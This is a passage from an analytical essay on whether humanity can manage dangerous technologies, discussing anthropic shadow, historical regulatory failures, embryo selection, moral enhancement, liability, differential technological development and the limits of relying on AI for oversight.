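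A selection effect might make even this evidence misleading. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, imagine a disaster such as a huge volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period and that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption and 500 have one, but people survive in only 50 of the latter. Of the 550 worlds with anyone left to study the past, only 50, or one in 11, have had an eruption. People there might put the risk at 9 per cent when it was really 50 per cent, which is 5.5 times as high. In general, if *P* is the chance of the disaster and *Q* the chance of surviving it, the risk is higher than the record suggests by a factor of

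(1 − *P* + *PQ*)/*Q*

The philosopher Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that surviving for a long time is evidence that the risk of disaster is low. Survivors do see fewer disasters than one would expect at a given level of risk, but he thinks this bias and the evidence from survival cancel out.

The same numbers can illustrate his argument. Suppose people look back over 11 periods, find one eruption, and wonder whether the chance of an eruption per period is one in two or one in 11. Humans would be about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods if the chance were one in 11. Given that they survived, a single eruption is about four times as likely if the chance is one in two. The second comparison alone favours the higher risk, but the two together favour the lower risk by about 280 ÷ 4, or roughly 70 to one.

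Thomas also imagines a Martian who watched the Earth from a safe distance. She could have seen humans die out, which humans themselves could not, but both now know the same facts about the Earth's past. He sees no reason why they should estimate the risk differently. His argument is persuasive, though he accepts that it depends on disputed ideas about how people should reason from their own existence. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that also rejects the effect, calls its conclusion extremely uncertain.

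The dispute hardly matters for nuclear war, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors who could record them. If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 90 per cent, the factor is only 1.06, and if survival is certain, it is exactly 1. The 81 years without nuclear war are therefore evidence of a fairly low annual risk.

A low risk of disaster doesn't necessarily mean that humans are managing a technology well. A reckless driver on an empty road may never have an accident. Humans may have avoided nuclear war through skill, through luck, or because leaders are too frightened to start one, and we can't tell which from survival alone. Survival is also no evidence of how well humans manage technologies that are only a few years old.

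### Why people failed

The cases do help to tell the explanations apart, because the delays had different causes.

| Technology | First serious warning | Effective action | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | 1973 in the US, 2021 worldwide | Interests |
| CFCs | 1974 | 1987 | Ignorance until 1974, then interests |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Partial | Rivalry |
| Climate change | 1965 | Partial | Interests and rivalry |
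| Airliners | Usually after a crash | Often within a few years | Ignorance |

Failures caused by ignorance give good support to the claim that humans are not intelligent enough to manage their technologies. A more intelligent species might have seen in 1930 that CFCs, which are too stable to break down near the ground, would drift upwards. But people could not have measured CFCs in the air before Lovelock built a sensitive enough detector in the 1950s, so instruments mattered as well as intelligence. Ignorance also delayed action in aviation, yet aviation now has the best safety record, so ignorance seems to do lasting harm mainly when the damage is slow, global or irreversible.

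Vested interests explain most of the delay in acting on leaded petrol, which partly supports the view that human motives are the problem. Midgley and his employers were clever enough to understand the warnings, and their cleverness helped them defend the product. However, people didn't need unusual motives to do better. Henderson and Patterson spoke out against leaded petrol and lost research contracts, but independent research, a regulator and the courts finally succeeded. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* also blames vested interests, along with scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful. Better institutions can change both how much evidence an authority needs and who pays for the research.

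Rivalry best explains the nuclear arms race. Leaders on both sides knew what the weapons could do, so this case supports the view that greater intelligence would not help much. The decline from 70,000 warheads to 12,000 shows that rivals can sometimes agree to reduce a danger, but such agreements can easily lapse, as New START did.

The successes support the view that institutions can make up for the limits of human intelligence. Aviation is an easy case because its failures are visible and limited. The ozone layer is a harder one because the danger was invisible, global and delayed by decades, yet people still dealt with it 13 years after the first warning. But they had cheap substitutes and only a few producers to persuade. Fossil fuels offer neither advantage, and a government that wants a nuclear weapon because it fears its neighbours would not be satisfied with a substitute.

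## Whether the capacity to manage can be raised in time

People have often learned to manage dangerous technologies, though sometimes decades late. Whether that is good enough depends on how fast their capacity to manage technology grows compared with the technology's power.

### The growth condition

As with Homer-Dixon's ingenuity gap, a shortfall will close only if the capacity to manage grows faster than the power of technology. If both grow at steady rates, the time it takes is

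ln(power ÷ capacity) / (growth rate of capacity − growth rate of power)

Suppose, for illustration, that managing technology requires twice the capacity people have. If that requirement grows by 3 per cent a year and people's capacity by 4 per cent, the shortfall will last about 70 years. If the rates are reversed, it will never end.

Many proposed remedies would raise general ability, which speeds up the growth of both technological power and the capacity to manage it. In the example, doubling both growth rates, to 6 per cent for power and 8 per cent for capacity, would halve the shortfall to 35 years. If each year of shortfall carries a 0.2 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would fall from 13 per cent to 7. But if power was already growing faster than capacity, doubling both rates would widen the gap twice as fast. Nobody knows which is growing faster, so nobody knows whether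 raising general ability would help or do harm.

Whether moving quickly helps also depends on whether the danger comes from the passing of time or from particular inventions. Each year with nuclear weapons brings some risk of war, so getting through the dangerous period quickly helps. If the danger lies in a step that may go wrong, such as releasing a new organism, hurrying only makes that step happen sooner.

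### Choosing embryos

Those who think humans are not intelligent enough want to raise human intelligence, which evolution does not seem to have maximised. The most developed proposal is embryo selection. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA from a few cells and calculate a polygenic score for intelligence, and the parents can then choose the embryo with the highest score.

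Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, derived an approximate formula for the average gain over an embryo picked at random. A slightly more exact version, in IQ points, is

gain = 15 × *r* × *m* / √2

Here *r* is the correlation between the score and IQ, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best of several random draws from a bell curve lies above the average. The value of *m* is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. The formula divides by √2 because the scores of one couple's embryos vary less than those of unrelated people.

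Each additional embryo therefore adds less to the gain. Going from ten to a thousand would only about double it, or multiply it by 1.7 under Karavani and colleagues' approximation. Accuracy matters more, because if a score explains four times as much of the variation in IQ, *r* doubles and so does the gain.

Estimates of the gain differ mainly because they assume genetic scores of different accuracy. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, assumed that the predicted IQs of a couple's embryos would have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires a score that explains about half the variation in IQ. No such score existed. Karavani and colleagues used a real score, which explained 4.3 per cent of the variation. They paired the genomes of young Greek men at random to make 500 imaginary couples and simulated their children. The essay *Embryo Selection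 For Intelligence* calculated a ceiling from the share of variation that common genetic variants could explain. The last estimate in the table comes from Nucleus, an American company that sells embryo rankings, as described in Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

| Estimate | Variation in IQ that the score explains | Gain from the best of ten embryos |
|---|---|---|
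| Shulman and Bostrom | 50% | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* (ceiling) | 33% | 9 points |
| Nucleus, according to Radar Digital | 19% | 7.2 points |
| Karavani and colleagues | 4.3% | about 3 points |

Nucleus also gives a figure of 14.3 IQ points, which is the difference between the best and worst of ten embryos. This overstates what a typical customer would gain, because hardly anyone would otherwise have chosen the worst. In September 2026 an American advertising watchdog found that the company had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus said it would appeal.

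A rival company, Herasight, claimed in 2025 that choosing among five embryos could give a gain of about 6 points, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Critics had warned that scores often pick up differences in families' circumstances, which are useless for comparing embryos with the same parents. According to Emily Merchant, quoted by UC Davis, a score for education explains about 15 per cent of the variation among unrelated white Americans but only about 5 per cent among siblings. Herasight's score seems to do better. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) reports that it kept about 88 per cent of its predictive strength in tests on more than 5,000 pairs of siblings. The company has not disclosed exactly how it builds the score, so outsiders can't fully check the result.

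The critics' estimate is not much lower. The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* describes a simulation of 100,000 families in which choosing among ten embryos with the best possible score of this kind gained 6 points. Herasight's score had a correlation of 0.36 with a short reasoning test in the larger group of siblings, which also implies a gain of about 6 points. The company's researchers raise the correlation to about 0.45, and the gain to about 7 points, because a short test measures ability imprecisely. This correction is reasonable for estimating gains in ability rather than in test results.

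An average gain does little to predict one child's IQ, however. Karavani and colleagues calculated that even if a polygenic score explained 15 per cent of the variation in IQ, a child of average parents chosen from ten embryos would have a one in four chance of an IQ below the population average. Nobody has checked such predictions against adults who were selected as embryos, because no company announced a baby chosen with polygenic scores until 2021.

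### A generation's delay

An embryo selected today would not become a thirty-year-old engineer or regulator until the late 2050s. Selection would also affect few children. About 3 per cent of American babies are born through IVF, and if all of them gained 7 IQ points, the national average for that year's births would rise by 0.2 points. The number with an IQ above 145 would rise by about a tenth, which could matter more if a few exceptionally intelligent people do most of the inventing or spot most of the problems. MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) reports Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that selection alone would probably not have drastic effects within 50 years.

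Iterated embryo selection would be much faster. Scientists would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs and sperm, make new embryos from these and select again, so that several generations pass in a laboratory before anyone is born. An essay in Slate cites Shulman and Bostrom's estimate that ten rounds, each choosing one embryo in ten, could raise IQ by up to 130 points. This figure is better read as a sign that the genetic variation exists than as a prediction, because nobody has ever had such a combination of variants and IQ tests can't measure so high a score. Nobody has produced a baby from eggs or sperm grown in this way. According to *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on the website Metaculus expected the first such baby, which would require only one round, by 2033.

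Embryo selection also raises ethical objections. IVF requires weeks of hormones and minor surgery, and it costs around $15,000 in the United States, so richer families would benefit first. Polygenic scores work less well for people without European ancestry, and Herasight's keeps only about two-thirds of its strength among African Americans. Carmi Lab's *Questions and answers on our paper* cites the forced sterilisations and mass murder that eugenics led to, and warns that variants linked to higher IQ are also linked to autism and anorexia. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) objects that companies press parents to make their children compete before they are born. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM, 2025) concluded that clinics should not yet use polygenic scores even to prevent disease, and it considers selection for intelligence outside its field.

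Defenders reply that parents already buy advantages for their children and prices may fall. This reply answers the objection about cost better than the one about competition. If every parent selects for test scores to keep up, nobody gains a better place at university, though society might still gain more capable people.

It is unclear whether those people would manage technology better or just make more of it. Bostrom calculated that making the world's 10 million scientists 1 per cent more capable would speed up science about as much as adding 100,000 scientists. Slate's essayist accepts that cleverer people would probably make fewer fatal mistakes, but shares Persson and Savulescu's worry that faster science would also bring dangerous weapons sooner. Studies of siblings could help answer the question. If the sibling with the higher score forecast better and had fewer serious accidents at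 work, but was no more likely to patent anything, that would favour selection. So far the studies have mostly looked at schooling, jobs and health, which don't distinguish managing technology from making it.

### Making people kinder

Persson and Savulescu, who blame human motives, want scientists to look for drugs or genetic treatments that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, as an addition to moral education. In 2008 they wrote that if such treatments ever proved safe, there would be strong reasons to make them compulsory.

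There is little evidence that such treatments work. In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues reported that men who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted strangers with more money. Declerck and colleagues repeated the experiment with several hundred men in 2020 and found no overall effect. Other experiments suggested that oxytocin makes people favour their own group, the habit Persson and Savulescu most want to weaken.

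The antidepressant citalopram looks slightly more promising. In 2015 Crockett and colleagues found that people on citalopram would give up about 73 pence per electric shock to spare a stranger, compared with 44 pence for people on a placebo. But they also paid more to spare themselves, so the drug may have made shocks seem worse rather than made people kinder. Even if it did make people kinder to a stranger in the next room, they might still vote against a tax that would prevent a flood in fifty years.

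Some evidence also supports reasoning, the remedy Harris prefers. In a study that Schwitzgebel and colleagues published in 2020, students who had discussed the ethics of eating meat in one class later bought meat in 45 per cent of their campus meals, down from 52 per cent. Meat purchases did not change among students who had discussed charity instead. The effect is small, but a class costs little and has no medical side effects.

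The most serious objection to moral enhancement is that somebody with ordinary human motives has to choose it. People who want to hurt others are the least likely to volunteer. If 8,000 people in the world are reckless enough to cause a disaster and only a tenth of them accept treatment, 7,200 remain untreated, no matter how many gentle people volunteer. Compulsion would reach more of them, but it would give a government power over its citizens' feelings, which it might well use to encourage obedience rather than altruism. Persson and Savulescu accept that the people who develop and apply the treatment will themselves be morally imperfect. They think this is equally true of parents and teachers, and we still rely on them. The comparison is fair for a mild treatment that people can stop taking but much weaker for a permanent one.

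If moral enhancement worked, however, it would satisfy the growth condition better than higher intelligence would, because making chemists kinder would not obviously speed up their work. To show that it works, researchers would need to find that treated people make real sacrifices to prevent distant disasters, and keep doing so for years.

### Forecasts, regulators and courts

Remedies that rely on culture and institutions do not have to wait for a new generation. Forecasting tournaments are among the cheapest. Training forecasters and scoring their predictions makes them more accurate over short periods, and a ministry could ask them how likely an accident is with and without a new rule. But investors can use the same methods to decide which inventions will be profitable. Better forecasts improve the management of technology only if someone with the power to stop a project acts on them,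 so the useful measure is how often they change decisions about safety.

Regulation can reduce the need for foresight. In 1960 a company asked the US Food and Drug Administration to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, did not know that the drug caused birth defects, but she thought the evidence of its safety was poor and kept asking for more. By the time doctors discovered the harm in late 1961, thousands of babies in other countries had been born with malformed limbs, but very few in the United States. US rules required the maker to show that a drug was safe, so Kelsey could prevent a disaster without predicting it. Such rules also slow the making of new technologies, which helps to meet the growth condition, although, as Wildavsky complained, they delay good drugs as well as bad ones.

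Liability makes companies pay for the harm they do. This gives the people who know most about a product a reason to look for its dangers, but it fails when the harm exceeds what the company owns. A company worth $10 billion might earn $100 million from a product with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, ten times the profit. But the company can't lose more than $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million, and it will sell the product. Compulsory insurance would help up to a point, since an insurer would charge more for dangerous designs. But no insurer could cover a trillion dollars, and after an existential catastrophe there would be no court to award damages. The lawyer Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts instead impose extra damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

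Researchers could test whether any of these measures favours managing by comparing countries or industries before and after a reform. The reform worked if serious accidents fell while useful products kept arriving at nearly the old rate. Aviation would easily pass this test. Accidents with engineered pathogens are too rare for this comparison, so researchers would have to rely on near misses and inspections.

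### Protection first

Some people think technology is hard to manage because of the situation technological species are in, rather than because of their members' minds. They often recommend, as Bostrom does, developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Bostrom named this approach "differential technological development" in 2002.

Speeding up only defensive research can reduce danger more than speeding up all research. If a dangerous tool will arrive in 20 years and the defence against it in 25, people will be exposed for five years. Doubling the speed of all research would still leave them exposed for two and a half years. If only the defence were developed a quarter faster, it would arrive at the same time as the tool, and there would be no exposure. Delaying the tool by five years would have the same effect.

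The best candidates are defences that work against many threats, including ones nobody has thought of. Better ventilation and filters, for example, remove airborne microbes from a room whether they are natural or engineered, and give an attacker almost no help. Vaccine research is harder to classify, because scientists who want to stop a virus often study what makes it spread. Sorting inventions into protective and dangerous ones therefore takes some of the foresight that people are supposed to lack. A country that holds back may also lose its lead to a rival that doesn't. Governments can avoid this risk by funding defences without restricting anything, which needs no treaty.

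Even a short delay can be valuable if people use it. Ten more years would have helped little with leaded petrol in the 1930s, when the industry controlled the research. So supporters of delay should be able to say what will be ready when it ends. A natural measure of success is whether the time between a new danger and a working defence shrinks from one technology to the next.

### Help from machines

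Some writers hope that artificial intelligence will supply the missing capacity without changes to human brains. It can already help with forecasting. In 2025 the European weather centre began running an AI model alongside its conventional forecasts. That October the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than the best AI system in its tests on general questions, but that AI would match them around the end of 2026 if the current trend continued. AI systems can also read far more reports than any official, which might help with dangers that depend on many scattered facts.

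The objection is that a species which struggles to manage its inventions would be relying on another invention it can't check, which repeats the original problem. This is less serious when people can check the machine's work. Meteorologists can compare tomorrow's forecast with tomorrow's weather, and a simple program can check every step of a formal mathematical proof. There is no such check on a machine's advice that a new microbe will be harmless for fifty years. Asking a second machine helps less than one might expect, because systems trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If each misses one danger in ten, both will miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but more if their mistakes overlap. Developers also may not notice for days what their own systems are doing, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

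Using AI to help manage technology also speeds up the building of new technology, perhaps more than any other remedy does. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often failed to recognise them. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers to improve the software, which then caught most of the designs. AI tools had created the weakness, but they also helped researchers find it in time. To tell whether AI overall helps people manage technology more than it helps them build it, one could track the share of such weaknesses that defenders repair before anyone exploits them, and see whether it rises as the systems improve.
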